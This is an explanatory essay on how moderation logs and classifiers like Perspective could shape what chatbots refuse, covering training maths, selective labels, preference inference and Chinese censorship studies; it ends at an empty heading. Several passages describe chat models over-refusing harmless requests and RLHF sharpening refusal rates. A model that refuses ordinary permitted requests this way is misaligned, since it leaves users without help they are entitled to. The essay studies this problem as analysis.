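# What AI models learn when content moderation records become safety training data

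## How moderation decisions become safety training data

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post online and removing, hiding or labelling whatever breaks a site's rules or the law. Paid staff, volunteers and software do this work, usually in some combination. Many sites keep a moderation log, which records each item, the action taken on it, who or what took the action, when, and sometimes why. They also have a written policy, which can differ from the rules their moderators enforce.

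A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This doesn't reliably teach it to refuse anything, so developers then add safety training, which teaches it which requests to decline and how. Safety training needs examples of unacceptable text, and moderation logs hold millions of them, already judged by people whom someone else has paid. A model trained on those judgments might also pick up moderators' habits that nobody wrote down and that the platform might not defend. There is little direct public evidence of this, because developers seldom describe their safety data in detail, and most of the evidence that exists covers only one step of this process at a time.

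### What a log entry holds

Here is an invented entry from the log of a neighbourhood forum.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | "Tenants of 14 Mill Street: meeting Thursday at 7. Bring your rent letters." |
| Action | Removed |
| Taken by | Moderator 212, after an automatic flag |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 21:14 |
| Reason | Other |

Moderator 212 may have removed the notice of a tenants' meeting because it looked like advertising, because it included a street address, because the author had posted it forty times that evening, or because the forum's owner dislikes such meetings. The recorded reason, "Other", fits all of these, so a model that learns from the entry has little more to go on than the text and the word "Removed". The entry also doesn't show whether the forum allowed alternatives, such as a warning or a version with the address blacked out, or whether the moderator considered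 them.

The log also omits posts that no moderator reviewed. Suppose the automatic filter flags the word "rent". A moderator then reviews the tenants' notices but never sees the chess club's. Anyone who treats every surviving post as approved will wrongly count the chess club's notices as posts a moderator decided to allow.

### How a model learns to refuse

In its public notice on model training, Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides the process into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict words, and post-training, which makes it more useful and safer. Refusals, defined here as a model's explicit statements that it will not do what the user asked, come mostly from post-training.

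Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to refuse. The developer collects requests and pairs each with the answer it wants. For example, a request for a phishing email is paired with a short reply declining to write it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the wanted answer more probable. For a request x and a wanted answer made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, it lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the words. The sum doesn't include the reason for a refusal, so the model has to generalise from whatever the refused requests happen to have in common.

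A reward model is a separate model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A's score is two points higher, it is about 88 per cent.

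In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the chat model tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. People never see most of these answers, so they influence the chat model through the comparisons used to train the reward model.

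### Through a classifier

Moderators' decisions could influence what a chatbot refuses in four ways, some much better covered by public documents than others. The best documented is through a moderation classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text for removal or harm. A developer can use the classifier to remove flagged passages from a language model's training data, or to score the model's answers in place of a reward model.

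The leading example is Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scores short texts between 0 and 1 for qualities such as toxicity, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Some of its models were trained on moderation records. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated reader comments going back to 2007, along with the tags moderators had used to record why they rejected a comment. Jigsaw used them to build eight models, including one for spam, one for "unsubstantial" comments and a catch-all named LIKELY_TO_REJECT. According to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017), the newspaper's moderators had been reading about 11,000 comments a day. With the new models, they could sort comments by likelihood of rejection and automatically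 approve those below a threshold such as 20 per cent. Other news outlets also adopted the catch-all score, so one newspaper's standards for comments began to govern discussions elsewhere.

The tags recorded only part of the moderators' judgment. Bassey Etim, the former community editor, recalled in Rieder and Skop's account that most rejected comments had been tagged simply "inflammatory", and that the moderators would have used more specific tags had they known what the tags were for. Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day* reports that new moderators needed a year to learn the job and that experienced ones knew hundreds of commenters, perhaps a thousand. They allowed "snowflake" as a word for liberals in general but rejected it as an attack on a particular commenter. Perspective scores each comment alone, without the thread or the author's history. When a rejection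 had depended on who was speaking to whom, the classifier could learn only the word patterns that happened to correlate with it.

There is also good evidence for the link from classifier to language model, but it mostly concerns a Perspective model that Jigsaw did not train on the Times moderators' tags. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. They counted 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models, and they name Google and DeepMind among the developers that have reported such filtering. Later work generally used only the main toxicity score, which Jigsaw had trained on ratings by paid crowd workers. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and they did not see the surrounding conversation either.

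Filtering also differs from teaching a refusal because it removes the flagged text before the language model is trained. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the loss most affects communities whose speech Perspective flags too often, including speakers of African-American English and LGBTQ people. Jigsaw documented little about its annotators or their instructions, so outsiders can measure the disparity but can't trace its cause. Jigsaw also retrained the service without clear notice. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent, so two developers who used Perspective a year or two apart may have filtered by quite different standards.

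Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which will run until December 31, 2026, and is not helping customers move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to language models that read a moderation policy from their instructions. Written policies therefore partly replace past decisions as the basis for moderation. WildGuard, one of the newer systems audited in the paper, still learned from labelled examples, which its makers sorted into 13 kinds of harm.

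### Through rewritten posts and required tests

A developer could use a log more directly by turning it into fine-tuning pairs. For the Mill Street notice, the developer, or a second language model, would write a request that might have produced the post, such as "Write a notice inviting the tenants of my building to a meeting about rent", and pair it with a polite refusal. The developer would do the same for every other removed post, and pair requests for the posts that stayed up with helpful answers. The wording of each request affects how broadly the model learns to refuse. A request that mentions one building keeps the lesson narrow, while "Help me organise tenants" would teach the model to refuse a whole activity because of one deletion. The log doesn't show which of the two the moderator would have wanted.

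This route remains hypothetical for raw platform logs. Anthropic lists non-public datasets from businesses among its training sources, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists data from third-party partners. Neither list mentions a platform's moderation log. Both descriptions are broad enough to include one, but they would fit almost any other purchased data equally well, so they are very weak evidence either way.

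Governments can pass their moderation priorities on to a model without sharing any moderation logs. A regulator lists forbidden topics and requires developers to test their models with questions about them, as China's rules for public chatbots do. The developer then trains the model until it passes. The list may well overlap with what the same government's censors have been deleting for years. Because the developer works from the list instead of logs, individual moderators' mistakes and disagreements don't reach the model. The priorities are also more explicit in the list than they would be in most logs.

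### Through a developer's own flagged chats

A company that runs a chatbot also has to moderate it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that pick out suspect content. Staff may then review that content before they warn a user or close an account. Records of this work form a moderation log of conversations with a model. Whether the company may train on them depends on its terms, and Anthropic's terms differ from OpenAI's.

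Anthropic's listed training sources include inputs and outputs "flagged for violating our Usage Policy". Consumers can opt out of having their chats used for training, but the opt-out does not cover chats flagged for safety review. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the relevant clause from the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. Under that clause, Anthropic will use flagged chats for "model improvement" to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. The exception is older than that version of the policy, since Wheeler (2025) noted it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* when Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out consent for training on consumer chats.

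It is unclear how far this affects Claude's own refusals. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* gives one specific use of flagged chats, which is training models for its Safeguards team. Those models presumably watch for misuse rather than talk to users. But the wording presents this use as an example, not a limit, and the broader notice doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of model. The terms therefore allow Anthropic to train Claude on flagged chats, but they are not evidence that it has used reviewers' flags to teach Claude to refuse anything.

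OpenAI describes no such exception. In *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), it promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out. The help-centre version of the page adds one qualification, for chats on which the user volunteers feedback, such as a thumbs-down. Training remained subject to the opt-out under the revised US privacy policy that took effect on September 10, 2026, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*. The contrast mostly disappears for people who never change the setting, since OpenAI may train on their conversations and its training page does not distinguish flagged ones from the rest.

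### From removing posts to refusing requests

A moderator judges whether a text somebody else has written may stay where others can see it, while a chatbot has to decide whether to help with a request. The right decisions can differ even when the text is the same. A platform has good reason to delete a comment full of slurs, but a chatbot should explain the words to a teacher who pastes in the comment and asks what they mean. A forum might leave up the question "How do I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" because it breaks no rule, but a chatbot shouldn't supply the instructions.

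A chatbot also has different choices from a moderator. It can help with part of a request, ask what the user is trying to do, refuse, or deflect by giving an answer that withholds the requested help without openly refusing. A log of removals contains no examples of partial help, clarifying questions or deflection. The mismatch is smallest for flagged chats, because the item is already a request. Even there, a reviewer's judgment about whether the user broke the rules doesn't determine what the model should have replied.

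If a model does learn from such records, it may inherit three things that researchers can look for. One is hidden priorities, which are patterns of enforcement that the written policy does not state. Suppose the Mill Street forum's moderators delete meeting notices but leave up angry complaints about rent. A model trained on their log will learn to treat meetings as the problem, regardless of the forum's rules about spam.

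Collateral suppression is the removal or refusal of harmless material because it resembles, or appears beside, material a moderator was targeting. In an early example, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's own tests found that its Perspective classifier scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Rieder and Skop explain that identity words can appear more often in comments that raters marked toxic, so the classifier learns to react to the words themselves. The corresponding fault in a chat model is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request.

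Moderation is inconsistent when two moderators, or the same moderator on different days, decide similar cases differently. The effect of this inconsistency on a model is harder to predict. Suppose the forum's moderators remove seven in ten notices like the Mill Street one, with no pattern to which ones. A classifier that fits their log well will score every such notice at about 0.7. A developer who blocks everything above 0.5 will block them all, including the three in ten that the moderators would have let through.

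## What can be inferred from decisions recorded without reasons

A score of 0.7 for the tenants' notices is an accurate forecast of what the Mill Street moderators do. It doesn't explain why they do it, because quite different causes can produce the same rate of removal. In a simple model with four causes, a moderator removes a post with text x when

w(x) + h(x) + e > t

Here w(x) is how badly the post breaks the written policy, h(x) is any extra weight that hidden priorities give to posts of its kind, e is chance, and t is the moderator's threshold for acting. Chance covers slips and tiredness. For a classifier given only the text, it also covers whatever else the moderator saw, such as the thread or the author's earlier posts, unless these correlate with particular wording.

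A log entry shows only whether the sum of w(x), the weight a post gets under the written policy, and h(x), the weight it gets from hidden priorities, passed the moderator's threshold. Lowering the threshold by one point has the same effect on the decision as raising h(x) by one point. Comparing moderators can help separate these two explanations, because a moderator with a low threshold is stricter about everything, while a hidden priority can make many moderators stricter about one kind of post. The decisions alone cannot separate w from h, however, because the two affect decisions only through their sum. Telling a stated rule from an unstated one requires reading the written policy.

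### How a habit becomes a rule

Developers usually train classifiers with a cross-entropy loss. If the classifier gives a post a removal probability of q, the loss is −log q when moderators removed the post and −log(1 − q) when they left it up. As in fine-tuning, the moderators' reasons are not part of the formula. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts about protests, 100 of which incite violence, and its moderators remove 90 of the inciting posts and 540 of the 900 peaceful ones. If the classifier can't distinguish the peaceful posts from one another, its total loss on them is −540 log q − 360 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.9 for the inciting posts.

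*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a model trained with cross-entropy on items labelled by many experts learns the average of the experts' probabilities, if it has unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. Real classifiers fall short of this. For example, a classifier that couldn't distinguish calls to burn down the town hall from calls to meet outside it would give all 1,000 posts the pooled rate of 0.63.

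The scores have no effect until a developer picks a cut-off.

| Who decides | Peaceful posts removed (of 900) | Inciting posts removed (of 100) | Decisions that match the log (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 540 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 630 |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 450 |

The moderators removed 60 per cent of the peaceful protest posts, so the classifier scores such posts at 0.6 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, removes them all. If the moderators had removed only 40 per cent, the classifier would have scored the posts at 0.4 and removed none. A cut-off of 0.7 would leave the peaceful posts up, as a policy against incitement requires, but it would match far fewer of the moderators' decisions. A developer who chooses the cut-off by agreement with the log will therefore choose the one that removes every protest post.

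If a developer turned this log into fine-tuning pairs for a chat model that samples its answers, the model would instead learn to refuse about 60 per cent of requests for peaceful protest posts, and each answer would be sampled independently. A user who asked three times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting help at least once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how refusals change with the random seed (the number that starts the sampling) and the temperature (a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers).

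Lower temperatures partly restore the effect of a cut-off. If refusing or helping were a single choice, a 60 per cent chance of refusal would rise to 69 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 88 per cent at 0.2. RLHF can also move the probabilities further apart. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible answers, the trained model gives each a probability proportional to its probability in the starting model times p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model is evenly split, 60 per cent of raters prefer the refusal and β is 0.1, the trained model will refuse about 98 per cent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer.

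Sharpening can also make a model better than the people who supplied its data. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on online chess games, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models limited to ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. The low temperature acts like a majority vote among the players, which removes many blunders because each player blunders in a different way. The model limited to 1,500 did not play above that rating, which Zhang and colleagues link to less variety in its data. Chess also has an independent test of good moves, which is the result of the game. In moderation, a majority vote improves decisions only if most moderators are right about the kind of post in question, and the log contains no independent test of whether they are.

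### When the wording reveals the moderator

The chess result assumes that examples are assigned to experts at random. Platforms may instead assign posts to moderators by language or region, which can change what a classifier learns.

Suppose two teams handle equal numbers of posts containing reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. One team removes 80 per cent of these posts and the other removes 10 per cent. If the text doesn't indicate which team handled a post, a classifier trained on their decisions learns the average removal rate, 45 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it leaves every post up, including those the strict team would have removed. If each team handles a different dialect, the classifier learns a rate of 80 per cent for one dialect and 10 per cent for the other. The same cut-off then bans the words for one group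 of speakers and allows them for the other, although nobody at the platform proposed such a rule.

Dialect can be an imperfect clue to which team handled a post and still determine what the classifier removes. When the strict team handles a share s of the posts in a dialect, the classifier's score for that dialect is 0.1 + 0.7s, which exceeds 0.5 when s is above about 57 per cent. If the strict team handled 60 per cent of the posts in a dialect, the classifier would remove all of them.

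Hiding the clue from the classifier would restore the 45 per cent average. Extra inputs therefore do not always help a predictive model, contrary to a common view in statistics that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes. Dialect is harder to remove than a spreadsheet column, though, because it is part of the wording that the classifier has to read.

It's also possible that the teams apply the same standard and that speakers of one dialect use the words as insults more often. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes the same difficulty with diagnoses, where differences between groups may reflect biased labels or real differences in health, and observation alone can't show which. A platform could check whether its teams apply the same standard by sending both the same posts.

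### Posts that nobody reviewed

In the examples so far, every post has had a decision, but some posts never get one, like the chess club's notices on the Mill Street forum. Suppose a larger forum's filter sends moderators 90 per cent of posts about rent and 10 per cent of all other posts, and the moderators remove half of the posts they see in each group. A developer who counts every surviving post as approved will calculate removal rates of 45 per cent for posts about rent and 5 per cent for the others, a ninefold difference caused entirely by the filter.

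Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge grants release, so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients they select.

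Moderation logs lack both decisions on unreviewed posts and the consequences that removed posts would have had if left up. Once a moderator deletes a call to gather outside the town hall, nobody learns whether the gathering would have turned violent. These gaps also make it awkward to test a new system on such a log. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

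A developer can correct some of this. If the log records every review, including those that ended in no action, the developer can divide the apparent removal rates by the review rates. In the rent example, that gives 50 per cent for both kinds of post. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the review rates. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for estimating a similar quantity, the probability that an item that deserves a label receives one, given its features.

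These corrections depend on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out for decisions in general. Every kind of post must have some chance of review. Among posts that look the same in the data, the reviewed ones must also resemble the unreviewed ones. User reports can easily break the second condition. Neighbours may report a notice because they know and dislike its author, while ignoring an identical notice from a stranger. When the people deciding know things that the record omits, the available methods may give only a range of possible answers.

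Differences between moderators supply some of the missing information. A lenient moderator leaves up posts that a strict one would delete, so the platform can see what follows from those posts. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers. Such differences can't help with posts that every moderator deletes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that this unanimity is likely where experts are confident.

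Ordinary testing may not reveal the gap. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied predictions of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, where the true outcome is unknowable for some patients. Models trained using different but equally defensible ways of filling in the missing labels performed similarly on patients with known outcomes, but could disagree drastically about the others. Likewise, a moderation classifier could do well on every reviewed post while its treatment of unreviewed posts depended on its developer's arbitrary choice of how to label them.

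### Values and mistakes that leave the same record

Even a complete log, with a review of every post, would leave the moderators' aims uncertain. The 540 removals of peaceful protest posts have at least three plausible explanations. The moderators may want to remove all protest posts but miss 40 per cent of them through haste. They may want to protect peaceful protest but mistake 60 per cent of it for incitement. Or they may disagree with one another, with six in ten removing every such post and four in ten removing none.

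The moderator numbers in the log would show a disagreement of that kind, because each person's removal rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent. But the numbers wouldn't show whether the cause was haste or confusion. A developer who wanted to keep the moderators' aims and discard their errors would need to know this, because they would have to remove all 900 posts from the training data if the cause was haste, and none if it was confusion.

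Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can be defined to produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Collecting more decisions doesn't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows the behaviour perfectly.

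Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function, and found absurd explanations among the simplest. In one, the moderator wants nothing and follows a script. In another, the moderator wants to make exactly the decisions in the log, for their own sake. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the moderator wants the opposite and always acts against those wants, adds almost nothing to the program's length. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, but their support for this is mostly qualitative.

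Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would take the absurd explanations seriously, and that people routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. Cases like haste and confusion are more troublesome for moderation, because both explanations are sensible and the shared assumptions may not favour either.

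Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give more familiar examples in *The Inversion Problem*. They cite research finding that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but they knew of no automated X-ray reader that takes fatigue into account. They also imagine a robot baseball umpire trained on human umpires' calls. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call a shorter, wider oval, so the robot would learn the oval. Anybody can see that error by checking the rulebook, whereas a rule against "inflammatory" comments gives no such clear outline to check against.

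The choice of explanation matters most when a model is used in a new situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring people's preferences from their choices. Even if people always choose well, many reward functions fit the same choices. One that always fits perfectly is the logarithm of each choice's probability, which only restates the behaviour. Reward functions that fit equally well can predict different behaviour when the consequences of actions change, as they do when the task changes from deleting posts to answering requests.

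Researchers can detect hidden priorities without knowing anyone's motives by comparing removal rates with the written policy, provided the policy is specific. Motives matter when a developer trying to correct the model has to decide which of the moderators' habits were mistakes.

### How much extra information helps

One way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a method for records in which only one expert assessed each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimate whether each confident prediction rests on the decisions of many experts or only a few. The final model learns from the experts' decisions where many of them appear to agree, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. On records from a child-abuse hotline, the method improved precision for high-risk cases that the usual outcome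 measure, placement in foster care, had not fully captured.

De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may also agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't validate the assumption. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to moderation logs. If every moderator on the Mill Street forum deletes tenants' notices, the method will treat the deletions as expertise. It is most likely to mistake a hidden priority for expertise when moderators enforce that priority most consistently.

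Inferences are more reliable when they draw on cases with known answers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, to learn how people's aims turn into actions. A platform could plant posts that clearly break or clearly satisfy its policy and measure each moderator's errors. It would have to assume that moderators make the same kinds of error on protest posts as on the planted ones.

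Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour with a small sample of careful judgments. They describe a study in which Facebook's news feed gave lower ranks to posts by friends of another race or religion, although users valued those posts just as highly when asked directly. The equivalent for a moderation log would be to have experienced moderators reconsider a few hundred randomly chosen past decisions, with the full thread and no time pressure. The log's timestamps could also show whether removals of similar posts rise towards the end of a shift, in which case tiredness is a more likely cause than principle.

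Experiments can also fail to reveal the reasons behind decisions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled users who repeatedly choose among options with unknown chances of success. A user who notices only 80 per cent of successes will treat an option that succeeds half the time as an unbiased user treats one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can never distinguish the two users. Deliberately causing failures exposes confirmation bias, because the biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing the same option. It doesn't expose the user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures correctly. By analogy, a platform could plant matching notices from tenants and chess players and show that moderators treat them differently. It might still not learn whether the moderators dislike tenants'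 meetings or overestimate the trouble they cause.

Recorded reasons, which look like the most direct remedy, are less independent of the verdict than they seem. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and forum comments, and collected 2,000 items per rule. For each item, twenty people said whether the features the rule prohibited were present. Twenty others saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

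People who judged only whether features were present produced more violations than people who judged whether the rule was broken. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Those who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so having to give a verdict seems to have affected which facts they recorded. Models trained on the feature labels found more violations than human judges did. The participants were online crowd workers applying invented rules, and the gap was small for comments, so it might be smaller among professional moderators. Even so, a reason such as "contains a slur" doesn't establish that the slur broke the rule, and a developer who treats it as proof will probably get a stricter model.

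Successful appeals identify some mistakes directly, but users choose which removals to appeal, so those removals may not be representative. Suppose users appeal 54 of the 540 removals of peaceful posts, and reviewers restore 45, or 83 per cent of those appealed. The share of all 540 removals that were wrong could still be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the other 486 were wrong, to 98 per cent, if all of them were. Reviewing 54 removals chosen at random would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points either way. Both methods measure agreement with the reviewers, so if reviewers share the moderators' hidden priority, they will uphold the removals it caused.

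Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions with the full context is probably the most useful of these remedies, because it avoids the selection problem and reduces the effects of haste. Reviewers from outside the platform could also reveal priorities that its own staff share, but a developer would then have to justify preferring the outsiders' judgment.

### What the model predicts

If this account is right, random disagreement should mostly average out. Suppose moderators press the wrong button in a fraction e of cases, regardless of the post. A removal rate of p then appears in the log as p + e(1 − 2p). As long as e is below one half, these errors pull every score towards 0.5 without moving any across it. Researchers can test this by adding random errors to a log and retraining the classifier. Its decisions should change mainly for rare kinds of post, because chance has more effect on small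 samples. If moderators remove 60 per cent of such posts on average, a log with only ten of them has about a one in six chance of showing fewer than half removed.

A classifier should learn systematic disagreements between moderators wherever a post's wording gives a clue to who reviewed it. If it is trained on the two teams' decisions, it should treat the two dialects differently, and that difference should disappear if the platform assigns posts to the teams at random. If the difference remained, the teams' different standards could not be the cause.

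Applying a cut-off to a classifier's scores should turn moderators' tendencies into nearly uniform decisions. If the classifier gives similar scores to all posts of one kind, it should remove nearly all of them when moderators removed clearly more than half, and almost none when moderators removed clearly less than half. Chat models should show a weaker version of this effect at low temperatures. A model that learned to refuse a request 60 per cent of the time should refuse it more often as the temperature falls. A rate that stayed at 60 per cent would count against this prediction.

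## What deletion records show about censors' priorities in China

Outsiders who study Chinese censorship usually have no written policy to compare with the removals. Batke and Edelson point out in *Service-Level Censorship* that the government sends its orders in secret and private companies carry out much of the work. Several research teams have therefore tried to infer the censors' priorities from deleted posts. Their evidence covers only the moderators' decisions, the first step between a moderation log and a chatbot. None of them trained a chatbot on the deletions, although other researchers have since looked for the same priorities in what language models refuse.

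### Posts copied before the censors reached them

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors had read them. The system later checked whether each post was still online. Deleted pages often carried a notice that showed why they were gone, so the researchers could tell censorship from a broken server. In the cases they timed, most removals came within 24 hours.

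The researchers chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and ranked them in advance by political sensitivity. They collected about 3.7 million posts on these topics and drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts on average. The sensitivity ranking was a poor guide to what they removed, which was 24 per cent of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17 per cent on the middle group and 16 per cent on the least sensitive.

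Timing was a better guide to censors' priorities. King and colleagues found 87 bursts, or sudden surges in posts on a topic, and identified the event behind each one. They said an event had collective-action potential if it involved offline protests or crowds, concerned people who had organised such action before, or stirred nationalism of a kind that had led to protests. Because the term originally described events, a sober comment on a riot counted as much as a call to join it. For these events, the removal rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times, while for government policies and other news it was slightly lower.

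To test whether criticism mattered, the researchers estimated what share of the removed posts and of the surviving posts criticised the state. They then used Bayes' rule to turn these shares into removal rates:

P(removed | critical) = P(critical | removed) × P(removed) / P(critical)

During three events with collective-action potential (Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), Chinese censors removed about 80 per cent of both posts critical of the government and posts supporting it. They removed about 10 per cent of both kinds of post on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. One deleted post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to protect people whose homes it demolished. Censors left up a post that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned Tiananmen.

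Some heavily censored events had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it. The two exceptions to the general pattern were pornography and criticism of censorship itself, which censors removed at high rates throughout the six months, whether or not there was a burst.

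King and colleagues think that censors first judge the event and then read posts to see which concern it. During riots in Zengcheng, for example, a censor would have had to separate posts about the riots from posts about the town's lychee harvest. A classifier given only the text of posts has to infer the event from place names, protest vocabulary and other features the deleted posts shared. The place names would not help it identify posts about a later protest in another town.

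### Posts written for an experiment

The 2013 study could only observe posts that had appeared online, and many sites hold some posts for review first. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 handwritten posts of their own between April and July 2013. In the main comparison, each account sent one post about an event with collective-action potential and one about an ordinary policy or scandal. One of the two, chosen at random, supported the government and the other criticised it. The results therefore couldn't depend on what sort of person chooses to write about protests.

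Writing about one of the four collective-action events raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Taking the government's side made almost no difference, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect included zero for 11 of the 12 events and topics. The researchers also tested two cases just outside their definition, a protest that spread only online and the annual march in Hong Kong, and found no clear effect for either.

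They then followed real bursts of posts that used sensitive names but didn't involve protests. Censors removed 12 per cent of posts about a viral love story set in Tibet, 10 per cent of those joking about a Xinjiang government office with a 54-character name, and 6 per cent of those about artists, including Ai Weiwei, and their cats. A classifier trained mostly on posts about protests could make the same mistake with "Tibet" or "Ai Weiwei" that Perspective made with identity words, and remove posts like these that censors left up.

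The sites' own software made mistakes of this kind. Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review, and together these sites held 40 per cent of all the posts in the experiment. The software seems to have relied mainly on keywords. Posts supporting the government's new policy on corruption used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking it, so the software held more of the supportive ones. Human readers accounted for nearly all of the extra censorship of posts about protests, and keyword review for only about 0.3 of a percentage point.

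King and colleagues also inferred which keywords the sites used by looking for words that were common in the held posts and rare in the others. Researchers can seldom check a rule inferred from removals against the rule itself, but King and colleagues had set up their own discussion site with standard Chinese software and obtained a keyword list that a supplier gave its clients. The list dated from April 2013 and included every keyword they had inferred from earlier events.

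The researchers had no such check for the broader pattern. In 2014 they wrote that there was no evidence whether somebody in the government had devised the rule about collective action or whether it had emerged from the work of many censors. Their 2013 paper was less cautious and presented the deletions as clear evidence of the government's intent.

### How much criticism the censors tolerate

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) object that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked for critical comments on its proposals. If censors spare criticism that the state has invited, counting it together with uninvited criticism makes them look more tolerant than they are. Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the 2013 aggregate data, studied censorship directives and concluded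 that a more conservative version of the original claim was justified.

The 2014 experiment answers part of this objection, although it predates it by five years. Its ordinary topics included a stock market crash and a gang-rape case involving the son of a well-known army performer. Officials probably didn't invite comments on the rape case. Across the ordinary topics as a whole, censors still treated criticism and support about equally. But the experiment can't show how much the consultations affected the 2013 figures.

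What a post criticises may also matter. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They tended to block challenges to the Party's leading role and tolerate complaints about the government's performance, but they were far more likely to censor criticism that combined the two. The sample was small, and people may answer a survey differently from how they act at work. King and colleagues found surviving posts that attacked one-party rule, but putting all critical posts into one category could still hide a difference like this. The evidence that criticism does not attract censorship is weaker than the evidence that protests do.

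### Sensitive words and provinces

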